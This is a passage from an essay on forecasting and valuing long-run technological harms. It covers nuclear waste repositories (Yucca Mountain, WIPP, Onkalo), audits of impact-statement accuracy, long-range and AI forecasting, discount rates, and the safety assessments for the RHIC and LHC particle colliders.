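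The department responded to such doubts partly by looking for natural and ancient parallels. At Peña Blanca in Mexico, radioactive particles from a uranium deposit have moved only a few yards in millions of years. Cave paintings in southern France have survived for 30,000 years in a wetter climate than Nevada's, which suggests that water tends to flow around caves and tunnels. The uranium deposit is good evidence about rock, but the paintings are weaker evidence because any that water destroyed can no longer be counted. Neither shows how a modern nickel alloy corrodes. The department also cited a separate model by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. That model suggested that the official dose estimates were probably too high.

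The Obama administration moved to abandon the project in 2010, after decades of opposition from Nevada, and Congress stopped funding it. The commission's staff later concluded that the repository would meet the long-term limits, but the commission never granted a licence.

### Holding society still

The assessment accounts for changes in climate and for earthquakes, but the rules require the department to assume that society, human biology, knowledge and technology remain as they were when it applied. The National Academy had found no scientific basis for predicting human activity, and thought it could be extrapolated with reasonable confidence only for decades, or at most a few hundred years.

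The rules prescribe a single break-in to the repository rather than requiring an estimate of how likely one is. In it, somebody exploring for groundwater drills through a corroded waste package without noticing, continues down to the aquifer and leaves the hole badly sealed. The department has to work out when a package would first be weak enough for this to happen. It calculated about 200,000 years, and a resulting median dose at the well of 0.01 millirem.

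Without this convention, the department could assume that future doctors will cure cancer, its opponents could assume that a city will stand on the mountain, and no evidence could settle the argument. Assuming that society stays the same means that every design is tested under the same social conditions. It also prevents the department from relying on future people to check their water or remember where the waste is.

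Fixing these assumptions in advance makes the result look more like a forecast than it is. Las Vegas, about 100 miles from the mountain, was founded in 1905, and assessors who had assumed a few years earlier that society would not change would have left it out. The prescribed break-in is also mild. It involves one hole, and nobody mines the repository for its metal or plutonium. The calculation counts only the waste that travels down the hole to the groundwater, so it leaves out any dose to drillers who bring radioactive material to the surface. The 0.01 means only that the repository would cope well with one particular accident, and how likely people are to do something worse remains unknown.

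### A burst drum in New Mexico

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant is a repository in a salt bed about 650 metres under the New Mexico desert. It opened in 1999 and takes tools, clothing and sludge that contain plutonium from making nuclear weapons. Its assessors also assume that people will behave as they do now or did in the recent past, so they expect drilling to continue at the average rate of the previous hundred years. The plant is in one of the country's busiest oil regions, and that average has risen considerably since the first application in 1996, which made the assumption out of date within a few decades.

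In the early 1990s, Sandia National Laboratories asked two teams of experts, including linguists, anthropologists and astronomers, how to warn people away from the site for 10,000 years. One team sketched fields of giant stone thorns and drafted a message with the line "This place is not a place of honor". The official plan is plainer, with an earth bank, granite pillars and buried rooms with inscriptions in several languages. Nobody can test whether any of these markers would work, and a monument might attract treasure hunters.

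On 14 February 2014, less than fifteen years after the plant opened, a drum burst underground. Workers at Los Alamos had packed it with nitrate salts left over from processing plutonium, and a wheat-based cat litter to absorb the liquid. Specialists had recommended a mineral absorbent, but the laboratory's written procedure specified an organic one. Organic material can react with nitrate salts and heat up. A small amount of radioactive material escaped to the surface, about twenty workers received low doses, and the plant did not bury waste again for nearly three years.

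Department of Energy investigators concluded that the accident had been preventable. Los Alamos had changed its procedure without properly reviewing the chemistry, and oversight officials had not caught the mistake. At the plant, the investigators found poor maintenance, a weak safety culture and a ventilation system that let some air bypass the filters.

The accident casts doubt on an assumption behind every long-term forecast, that the people filling the repository will put in what the documents describe. It does not show that the salt will fail to contain the waste for 10,000 years. Performance assessments can include some human error, as the one for Yucca Mountain did by allowing for undetected defects. But analysts can only estimate the chance of mistakes they have thought of, and probably no one would have listed the wrong cat litter. While a repository is open, inspecting drums probably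 does more for later generations than refining the warning signs.

### Onkalo

Finland is the country closest to burying spent fuel permanently. On 22 October 2026, eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reported that the government had licensed the Onkalo repository, on the country's west coast. Its operator, Posiva, belongs to the two companies that run Finland's nuclear power stations.

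Posiva will seal the fuel in iron and copper canisters, surround each with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, and place them in bedrock about 430 metres down, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026). The aim is to contain the waste for at least 100,000 years and perhaps a million. tv3.lt's *Pavojingą kurą laidos po žeme* reports that, by Posiva's figures, the fuel will be roughly as radioactive after about 100,000 years as the ore it came from. Jaakko Leino of STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, says in Mediafax's *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume* (2026) that safety depends on the canister, clay and rock together, not on any one of them.

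That matters because scientists disagree about how fast the copper canisters will corrode. Some Swedish researchers argue that copper corrodes faster in oxygen-free water than the designers assume. In 2018 a Swedish court advised against approving a similar repository until the operator resolved doubts about the copper, but the government approved it in 2022.

Finland's rules limit the radiation dose to people for at least several thousand years, and after that they limit how much of each radioactive substance may escape. Regulators then don't have to guess how people will live in year 500,000, but the public finds it harder to relate release limits to their own health.

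STUK's assessment could have stopped the project, because the government needed a favourable opinion before it could grant the licence. The ministry originally asked for that opinion by the end of 2023, and STUK gave it in August 2026. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that even with the licence, Posiva must finish its tests and pass a STUK inspection before it can start, and has not set a starting date.

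Within ten years Posiva must also give STUK a new safety assessment and an updated case for long-term safety. This is better than a single forecast made before the first canister is buried, because it lets the regulator use what workers learn underground. Posiva expects to bury up to 60 canisters a year, about 3,300 in total, and to close the Onkalo repository in the 2120s, so most of the people who will decide how to seal it have not been born yet. Responsibility then passes to the Finnish state, for which Posiva must preserve the essential records.

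### Sealing the waste or keeping it within reach

Engineers call waste retrievable if people can get it back out without unreasonable difficulty. Supporters of retrievability argue that later generations may know more and may find a safer way to treat the waste, discover a fault in the canisters, or want the uranium and plutonium left in spent fuel. This argument from option value also fits Thompson's view that future people should make their own decisions. French law requires the country's planned repository to be reversible for at least a hundred years.

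The opposing argument is that an open repository is a burden as well as an option. Somebody has to guard it, pump out water, maintain the tunnels and train successors, all for waste from electricity that other people used. A war or an economic collapse could end this work and leave the tunnels open. In 1995 a committee of the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, concluded that final disposal was the more ethical choice because future societies might neglect a store that needs watching. EPA quotes this opinion in its 2008 rule.

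The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because sealing a repository does not make retrieval impossible. Any society that can build a deep mine could probably dig the canisters out, though at great expense, and closed tunnels would be safer for a society that has lost this ability. Nobody can realistically recover radioactive material once it has spread through an aquifer, so a retrievable repository also needs monitoring that can detect a fault before the waste escapes.

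It therefore seems best to keep the waste retrievable while the repository is operating and being monitored, and then to seal it. American licensing rules roughly follow this approach, requiring a design that allows the waste to be removed for at least fifty years after burial begins. It is harder to decide who should pay for keeping the repository open. Finland collects money for waste management in a national fund, which is fairer than leaving the cost to people alive in the 2120s, provided the fund lasts.

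The United States has ended up with watched storage without choosing it. In 2004, the Court of Appeals counted more than 100 temporary storage sites for nuclear waste in 39 states. The waste there is easy to retrieve, but somebody has to guard it until the country opens a repository.

The argument for sealing a waste site depends on barriers that will last longer than people will guard the site. It cannot justify sealing the solvent plant's pit, because the pit's liner will fail while the waste is still dangerous.

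## How well long-run effects can be forecast and valued

Nobody alive today will learn whether the dose forecasts for Yucca Mountain were right, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be checked against what happened, which gives some idea of how far to trust the longer ones. An assessor also needs a way to compare a loss in 200 years with a cost today, and the usual method, discounting, can reduce the value assigned to that loss to almost nothing.

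### Checking old impact statements

Few people go back to see whether an impact assessment was right. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand (EIANZ), reports only a handful of studies that have checked.

Paul Culhane describes an American audit of environmental impact statements in a paper in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987) and in a book published that year with Friesema and Beecher. The team drew a random sample of 150 statements filed between 1974 and 1978, and from these chose 29 projects, including dams, highways, nuclear plants and housing. The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts, of which fewer than a quarter included a number, almost two-thirds were purely verbal, and only one included a probability.

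Vague forecasts are hard to get wrong. According to the impact statement for a housing development in St. Paul, Minnesota, local schools had room for the extra pupils. Enrolment had fallen so far that this would have been true whether the development added no children or doubled the number at the nearest school.

The team looked for evidence on 239 of the forecasts, using agency records and interviews, and rated each one case by case. Culhane groups the ratings into four ranks:

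- 69 forecasts (29%) were close to what happened, or arguably so;
- 85 (36%) were harder to fault than to confirm, mostly because they were so vague that the outcome fell within their range;
- 65 (27%) were wrong in some less clear-cut way, for example because the effect was noticeably larger or smaller than predicted;
- 20 (8%) were plainly wrong, or missed or badly understated a harmful effect.

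One of the plainly wrong forecasts concerned a new suburb in Virginia, next to a firing range. The impact statement said there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range", but in 1983 military police hit several houses and yards with a few dozen stray bullets.

Culhane concludes that the forecasts were "not inaccurate", and the double negative is deliberate. The team found only three effects that nobody had anticipated, and only one of them was harmful. This is reassuring about the first few years of a project, but the auditors were looking for about five years of data after completion, so they would have found nothing wrong with the solvent plant. Forecasts about controversial effects, which decisions are most likely to depend on, also had the lowest average accuracy.

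Forecasts of accidents need a different test, because most projects never have a serious accident. Hunsaker and Lee, in the same volume, picked projects that did and compared what happened with the assessment. For the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, regulators had estimated that a large loss of coolant would give the surrounding population a combined dose of about 1,100 person-rem. After the 1979 accident, estimates of the actual dose ranged from 300 to 3,500 person-rem and averaged 1,900. The forecast dose was about right, but the regulators had analysed a large pipe break, and the accident happened because a valve stuck and operators switched off the emergency pumps. At an oil store in Louisiana, assessors had expected only localised fires. In 1978 a blowout there released 72,000 barrels, killed a worker and burned for six days.

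*Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) scored only predictions that were quantified, critical and testable. Buckley reviewed 181 statements, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. Even these predictions averaged only 44% accuracy. They were less accurate where they underestimated the damage, which is the more serious error, averaging 33% against 53% where the damage was as predicted or milder.

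*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, a British audit published in 2000, reports a better headline figure. It covers 865 predictions from 28 projects. The auditors could check 488 of them, and judged 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate. Only 44% of all 865 were both checkable and at least nearly right. The three audits used different scoring, so averaging their results or reading a trend into them would be misleading. In both the American and the British samples, a large share of the predictions could not be tested properly. That is the easiest fault to fix, since an agency could require each prediction to include a number, a date and a way of measuring the result.

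### Forecasts over 25 years

Testing forecasts that span decades means waiting decades for the outcomes, and hardly anyone has done this. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce its first result. Old forecasts are a poor substitute because many are too imprecise to score, and others can't be checked because nobody still collects the necessary figures.

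One rare exception began as a side project in 1988, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 forecasters the same question, and also which national borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

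They used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The "average rate" columns below show the score a forecaster would get by giving every country the same probability, the actual frequency of change, which researchers could calculate only afterwards.

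| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: average rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasting error grew with time on both topics, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Experts could still distinguish between countries on the 25-year nuclear questions, giving an average probability of 72% to those that went on to test weapons and 9% to those that did not. Experts on borders and secession forecast no better than non-experts.

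Some people can therefore forecast 25 years ahead on some subjects, which sceptics had called impossible, but the evidence is thin. The whole nuclear result depends on three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and the researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, whereas new technologies rarely move slowly.

The study also found that forecasters who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more mostly raised it too little for longer periods. This common mistake matters for anyone assessing small risks. If an event has a constant yearly chance *p*, the chance of at least one occurrence in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. A 1% yearly chance becomes 63% over a century, and a 0.1% yearly chance, which an official might well ignore, becomes 18% over 200 years.

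The results for nuclear war are less comforting. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while the others put it at 13%. None was used, so the experts scored better. If one had been used before 2007, they would have scored worse than the others, 0.85 against 0.73. The two groups' forecasts for the next hundred years were almost the same, at 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record doesn't help to estimate the risk over a century.

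### Experts and superforecasters on catastrophe

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters forecast global disasters up to 2100. The superforecasters had an excellent record on questions about the next year or two. Participants argued with one another and could earn money by persuading others. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

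According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, with a median of 12% among experts and about 2% among superforecasters for a catastrophe caused by AI.

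In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that months of argument changed hardly anyone's mind. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports their own side when they could only be proved wrong far in the future. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones. The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, where such risks are a favourite subject, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

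By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

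The experts were less wrong about AI, but the scores do not show that they are also closer to the truth about catastrophe. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, and accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the long-run risks. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a formula that predicted no change. Such a formula has an advantage because most dramatic events do not happen in any given two years. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so an assessor should ask many people instead of one consultant. The tournament leaves a range of 1% to 6% for the risk of extinction by 2100, with no tested way to narrow it.

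Even that range may partly reflect how the organisers asked the question. In a separate survey, members of the public who answered in odds, such as one in a million, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. The answer format probably affects experts less, but nobody had tested how much less.

### AI forecasters

AI systems that read the news and produce probabilities have nearly caught up with professional human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares a team of ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20. Professionals still took the top four individual places. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have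 likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another test.

These contests cover events in the next few months. According to Metaculus, typical questions in the spring round were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before mid-March. Someone who reads widely and knows how often similar things happen can do well on such questions, because most of what decides the answer already exists. The answer to a question about the next 200 years depends on inventions, laws and wars that are still to come.

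The other difference is that AI forecasters can practice repeatedly on the same past events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how developers give a bot only the data available at some past date, see how it does, change its instructions and run it again. People can't do this because they can't forget the outcome and start over. But the method requires a stock of past questions with known answers, and no such stock exists for the effects of a new technology over two centuries. AI may turn out to be better than people at very long forecasts, but nobody yet has a test that could show it.

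An AI forecaster could still help the solvent plant's assessors, because it could easily turn one vague sentence about the liner into dozens of dated predictions, such as the strength of the plastic after two, five and ten years. If the early predictions proved wrong, the regulator would have a reason, while the pit was still half empty, to doubt the forecast for year 100.

### Why error grows with time

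Small errors in an assumed growth rate compound over time. Suppose one analyst expects demand for the plant's groundwater to grow by 1% a year and another expects 2%. Their forecasts differ by about a tenth after ten years, but after 200 years the first is 7 times today's demand and the second is 52 times.

People also react to events and to forecasts. In one project from Culhane's audit, the US Army Corps of Engineers deepened a harbour channel in Massachusetts because its economists expected deeper tankers to use it. The number of deep ships fell instead, because their main customer, a power station, closed as national energy policy changed. A forecast can even prevent the outcome it predicts. If the assessment of the solvent plant persuades a later government to dig up the waste, there will be no leak, and the assessors will seem to have exaggerated the risk.

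Forecasters of long-run effects also lack the feedback that weather forecasters get the next morning. Consultants who predict a leak in year 200 will never learn whether they were right, nor will their students, so a firm that habitually underestimates harm will not lose business for it.

Lastly, the effect of a decision is the difference between two futures, only one of which will happen. Even a perfect forecast of the pit would not tell the assessor the effect of burying the waste, because the assessor also has to forecast what would happen to the waste otherwise. By 2150 there may be a cheap way to destroy solvents, which would favor warehouse storage, or the warehouse may have burned down in 2090.

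Some distant forecasts are still better than others. Engineers can say more about how a plastic will degrade than historians can about who will live by the river, and the million-year models of nuclear waste repositories likewise rely on rock being more predictable than people.

### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think the problem is more fundamental. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Sparing her seems right, but Hitler is among her descendants. Almost any act affects who meets whom and which children are born, and those effects spread for as long as there are people. Anyone can foresee only a tiny part of them. If the rightness of an act depends on all its effects, Lenman argues, nobody has any real idea which acts are right.

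The obvious answer is that the unknown effects cancel out. Killing the woman might have led to a tyrant just as easily as sparing her, so the bandit can ignore both possibilities. John and MacAskill use this kind of reasoning in their test for which distant effects an assessor may ignore.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts this answer for what she calls simple cluelessness but finds a harder kind, which arises when there are real reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. For example, cheap solvents may make the country richer, and richer countries do more medical research but also build more chemical plants. An assessor can't assume that these effects cancel out. One who puts the net effect at +5 could not explain why it shouldn't be −5, and a small change in that guess may outweigh everything the study measured.

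The main reply is that some effects last. Most fade or get mixed up with everything else, but an extinct species stays extinct, and so would humanity. A botanist can know that a plant wiped out this year will be missing in 200 years without predicting any politics. As with repeated risks, an effect with a yearly chance *q* of ending survives *T* years with probability (1 − *q*)^*T*. The chance that it lasts 200 years is 13% if *q* is 1%, and 82% if *q* is 0.1%. For a true extinction, *q* is close to zero unless somebody learns to bring the species back.

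This reply is good but incomplete, and it gives assessors a reason to concentrate on irreversible harm. If a loss is permanent, they need to forecast only whether it will happen, not whether its effects will last. They still have to estimate how likely the extinction is and how much the decision changes that likelihood, and the two groups in the tournament gave probabilities of human extinction that differed by a factor of six. When the estimated probability is very small, assessors must also allow for mistakes in the safety argument itself.

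A precaution against permanent harm may also do permanent harm itself, as in Sunstein's example of replacing coal with nuclear power. An assessor can reasonably say that losing an aquifer for a thousand years is bad and that burial makes that loss more likely. A claim to know the sum of all effects on the whole future is harder to justify, and no assessment needs to make one.

### What a distant loss is worth today

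Suppose the pit is certain to cause $1 billion of damage in exactly 200 years. To estimate how much should be spent now to prevent it, economists divide the damage by (1 + *r*)^200, where *r* is the annual discount rate. The result is about $2.7 million at a rate of 3% and about $137 million at 1%.

If a safer process costs an extra $10 million, it is a bargain at a discount rate of 1% and a waste of money at 3%. Both rates look ordinary, but the choice between them changes the estimated benefit by a factor of fifty. Engineers may argue for months over whether a leak has a 20% or a 40% chance, which changes the estimate by a factor of two.

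One argument for a high discount rate is that money can grow. If $2.7 million invested at 3% a year becomes $1 billion in 200 years, it would be foolish to spend $10 million now to prevent $1 billion of damage then, because a smaller fund could pay for it. This is correct if the investments really do earn 3% for two centuries, nobody spends the fund on something else, and money can compensate for the harm. Money can perhaps compensate for a poisoned aquifer when there is another water source nearby, but not for the harm to people who fall ill before anyone notices the leak.

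The standard way to choose a rate goes back to the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1928:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and *η* (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. *δ* (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, which reduces the weight of future welfare only because it comes later.

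The term *ηg* puts Schelling's point about wealthy successors in mathematical form. Few people object to the idea, but it has the same limits in this form. Growth may stop, and if *g* is negative the term lowers the discount rate. A catastrophe large enough to impoverish people would also lower *g*, so an analyst who assumes steady growth when valuing it leaves out part of the harm. Richer people also tend to pay more for health and for rare natural places, which can offset much of the discount on those losses.

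The main disagreement is over *δ*, the rate at which welfare is discounted purely because it comes later. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", and most philosophers who have written about it agree. One death today counts for as much as 7 deaths 200 years from now if *δ* is 1%, and as much as 369 if it is 3%. The later deaths are just as bad for the people who die, and when someone is born seems no better a reason to count their death for less than where they are born.

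Defenders of discounting future welfare argue that people visibly prefer good things sooner, and that a democratic government should perhaps respect this preference. But a person's impatience about her own life does not entitle her to discount other people's welfare. Defenders also argue that there may be nobody alive in 200 years. That is a good reason for a small *δ*, but the *δ* then reflects only the chance that nobody survives, and the welfare of anyone who does survive still counts in full.

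The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the strongest defence of counting future people's welfare for less. If all future people count fully and investment is productive, the present generation might have to save most of what it earns for an endless line of successors. Arrow thought morality could not require this. Derek Parfit had already answered that we should limit how much one generation must sacrifice, rather than pretend that suffering matters less because it comes later. This seems right especially for technological harm, because refraining from poisoning someone's water is a much smaller demand than saving most of one's income to make them richer.

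The disagreement has large practical effects. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government used a *δ* of 0.1%, an *η* of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, a critic of the review, used a *δ* of 1.5%, an *η* of 2 and growth of about 2%, which gives about 5.5%. If the rates stay constant for 200 years, the present value of the $1 billion is about $62 million at Stern's rate and about $22,000 at Nordhaus's. A survey of some 200 economists by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, published in 2018, found a median long-run discount rate of 2% and a median *δ* of 0.5%, although the most common answer for *δ* was zero.

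Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use a lower one for the distant future. Suppose 1% and 3% are equally likely to be correct. The present value of the $1 billion is then either $137 million or $2.7 million, and the average is about $70 million. A constant rate of about 1.3% gives the same value, while the midpoint of 2% gives only $19 million. The further away the damage, the more the low rate dominates the average, so the effective rate falls with time.

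The UK Treasury adopted declining rates in 2003 in its Green Book, the official guide to judging public spending:

| Years from now | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% |
| 126–200 | 2.0% |
| 201–300 | 1.5% |
| 301 and over | 1.0% |

Applying these rates year by year gives the $1 billion a present value of about $6.2 million, six times its value at a constant 3.5%. The safer process costs $10 million, so it would still fail the test. The Green Book later added lower rates for effects on life and health, starting at 1.5%, and the process would probably pass with those. The result could therefore depend on whether an official classifies the damage from the pit as harm to health or to property.

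In 2023 the Biden administration told US agencies to use a discount rate of 2% in cost-benefit analyses of major regulations, with lower rates for the distant future. President Trump revoked this guidance in January 2025 and restored the 2003 version, *Circular A-4*, under which agencies calculate costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%. At 7%, the $1 billion is worth about $1,300. The 2003 guidance states that effects across generations raise special ethical questions, and it allows but does not require an additional calculation at a lower rate.

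An impact statement under NEPA doesn't have to value effects in money, so its writers can avoid this problem by reporting how many people would become ill, how severely, in which years and for how long. Where an agency does use a discounted total, it could print those figures beside it, so that whoever signs the permit knows that the $1,300 represents a ruined aquifer.

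## Particle colliders: judging a very small chance of total catastrophe

The solvent plant's leak is fairly likely and would harm one river valley, but particle physicists have twice had to assess a harm that is very probably impossible and would kill everybody. In the late 1990s Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was finishing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Ten years later CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was preparing the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which reaches far higher energies. Before each machine started, some people feared it would destroy the Earth.

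*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) traces the first alarm to July 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who was worried about black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that RHIC could not credibly make one, but he mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that it might make a strangelet. He wrote that a strangelet disaster was not plausible either. Newspapers still took up the story, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report.

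### The feared mechanisms

Ordinary atomic nuclei contain up and down quarks. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contained many strange quarks. Nobody has found one. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, but a negatively charged one would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) describe how such a strangelet might sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

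Jaffe, Busza and colleagues list four conditions for a collider to cause a catastrophe by making strange matter in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, their report for Brookhaven, which they revised and published in 2000. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do damage, it would have to be most stable with a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make such a lump. They considered each of these unlikely.

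The second fear was a black hole that swallows the Earth. At RHIC, even on very generous assumptions, gravity would be about 10²² times too weak to form one. The LHC was a less simple case because, under some theories with hidden extra dimensions of space, its collisions could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate instantly, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had seen a black hole evaporate.

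The third was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough disturbance might tip a small region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy the Earth, and eventually everything else in its path.

### Evidence from the Moon and exploding stars

The main argument for safety is that similar collisions have long occurred in nature without causing a catastrophe. Cosmic rays are atomic nuclei and other particles that travel through space, some with more energy than any collider can produce. They have been hitting each other and other matter for billions of years.

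Comparison with natural collisions works well for limiting the estimated risk of vacuum decay. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei have happened close enough for their effects to have reached us. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its planned ten years. If none of the natural collisions set off a decay, the chance that RHIC would do so is below about 2 in 10³⁶. The bound is weaker for nuclei as heavy as gold, at 2 in 10²⁶, because they are rarer in cosmic rays.

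Strangelets are harder to rule out. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its surface directly, and it has not turned into strange matter. How much that proves depends on which of those impacts resemble a collision at RHIC:

| Lunar impacts accepted as a fair test | Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe in ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 2 in 100 billion |
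| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 in a million |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | no useful bound |

Jaffe and colleagues took the first row very seriously because they thought that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets and that iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. But the impacts most like RHIC's own collisions gave no reassurance.

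The argument also has a gap. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out moving slowly and settle in the surrounding material. On the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and a strangelet would probably move so fast that the next nucleus it hit would break it up. If strangelets form only at rest relative to the collision, the Moon's survival is not evidence that RHIC is safe.

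Dar and colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. A few of these collisions are nearly head-on and would leave slow strangelets, which would drift into the gas from which new stars form. Each contaminated star would eventually explode like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits the chance of a catastrophe at RHIC to 2 in a billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years. This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted more than a ten-millionth of a second, but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, could destroy the Earth without harming a star.

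Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory rather than on these bounds. One deliberately generous model gave a chance of about 2 in 10³⁵ that RHIC would make a typical dangerous strangelet.

In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a subtler flaw. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to record its destruction. Even in a universe where planets are often destroyed this way, every observer would live on one that had survived. They corrected for this by using estimates of when planets formed, and calculated an upper bound on the risk of one in a trillion per year.

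### Eight white dwarfs

CERN's first safety report on the LHC, in 2003, relied on the claim that black holes evaporate. The following year William Unruh, an expert on the subject, published doubts about whether they do. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano asked what would happen if black holes did not evaporate.

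A microscopic black hole would grow slowly, because atoms are almost entirely empty space and it would rarely hit anything. Its growth rate depends on the number of dimensions. In some cases the Earth would outlast the Sun's normal lifetime, but with five dimensions Giddings and Mangano could guarantee the Earth's survival for only about 300,000 years, which is too short to protect later generations.

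Giddings and Mangano then turned to cosmic rays and met the same problem as on the Moon. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would shoot straight through the Earth, whereas one made at the LHC might stay. They needed something dense enough to stop a fast black hole. Neutron stars are dense enough, but their magnetic fields slow incoming cosmic rays too much for a fair comparison. White dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of ordinary stars, are less dense, and many also have strong magnetic fields. They found eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. If the LHC could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays would have made them in these stars too, and the stars would no longer exist.

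This argument is better than the earlier ones because it gives more than one reason to expect safety. Black holes probably evaporate. If they don't, they would probably keep an electric charge, so even the Earth would stop the ones made by cosmic rays. The evidence from white dwarfs is needed only if both expectations are wrong.

Giddings and Mangano's analysis still has critics. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, argued that black holes smaller than they had assumed might pass through a white dwarf without being stopped. Giddings and Mangano replied to another of his objections within weeks, but according to Johnson they had not answered this one by late 2009.

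CERN's own safety group drew on their work in its *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). The group wrote that the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions would already test the model behind the safety argument on strangelets. Such a trial could still end in catastrophe, since one strangelet would be enough, but a thousand collisions carry far less risk than the billions planned for each year.

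### Multiplying by the lives at stake

In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven reviewers said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 on the chance of catastrophe left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after the physicist Adrian Kent objected. In their revised paper, which has bounds ten times tighter, they do not try to decide what risk is acceptable. Brookhaven's website still carried the first version in April 2003, according to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003).

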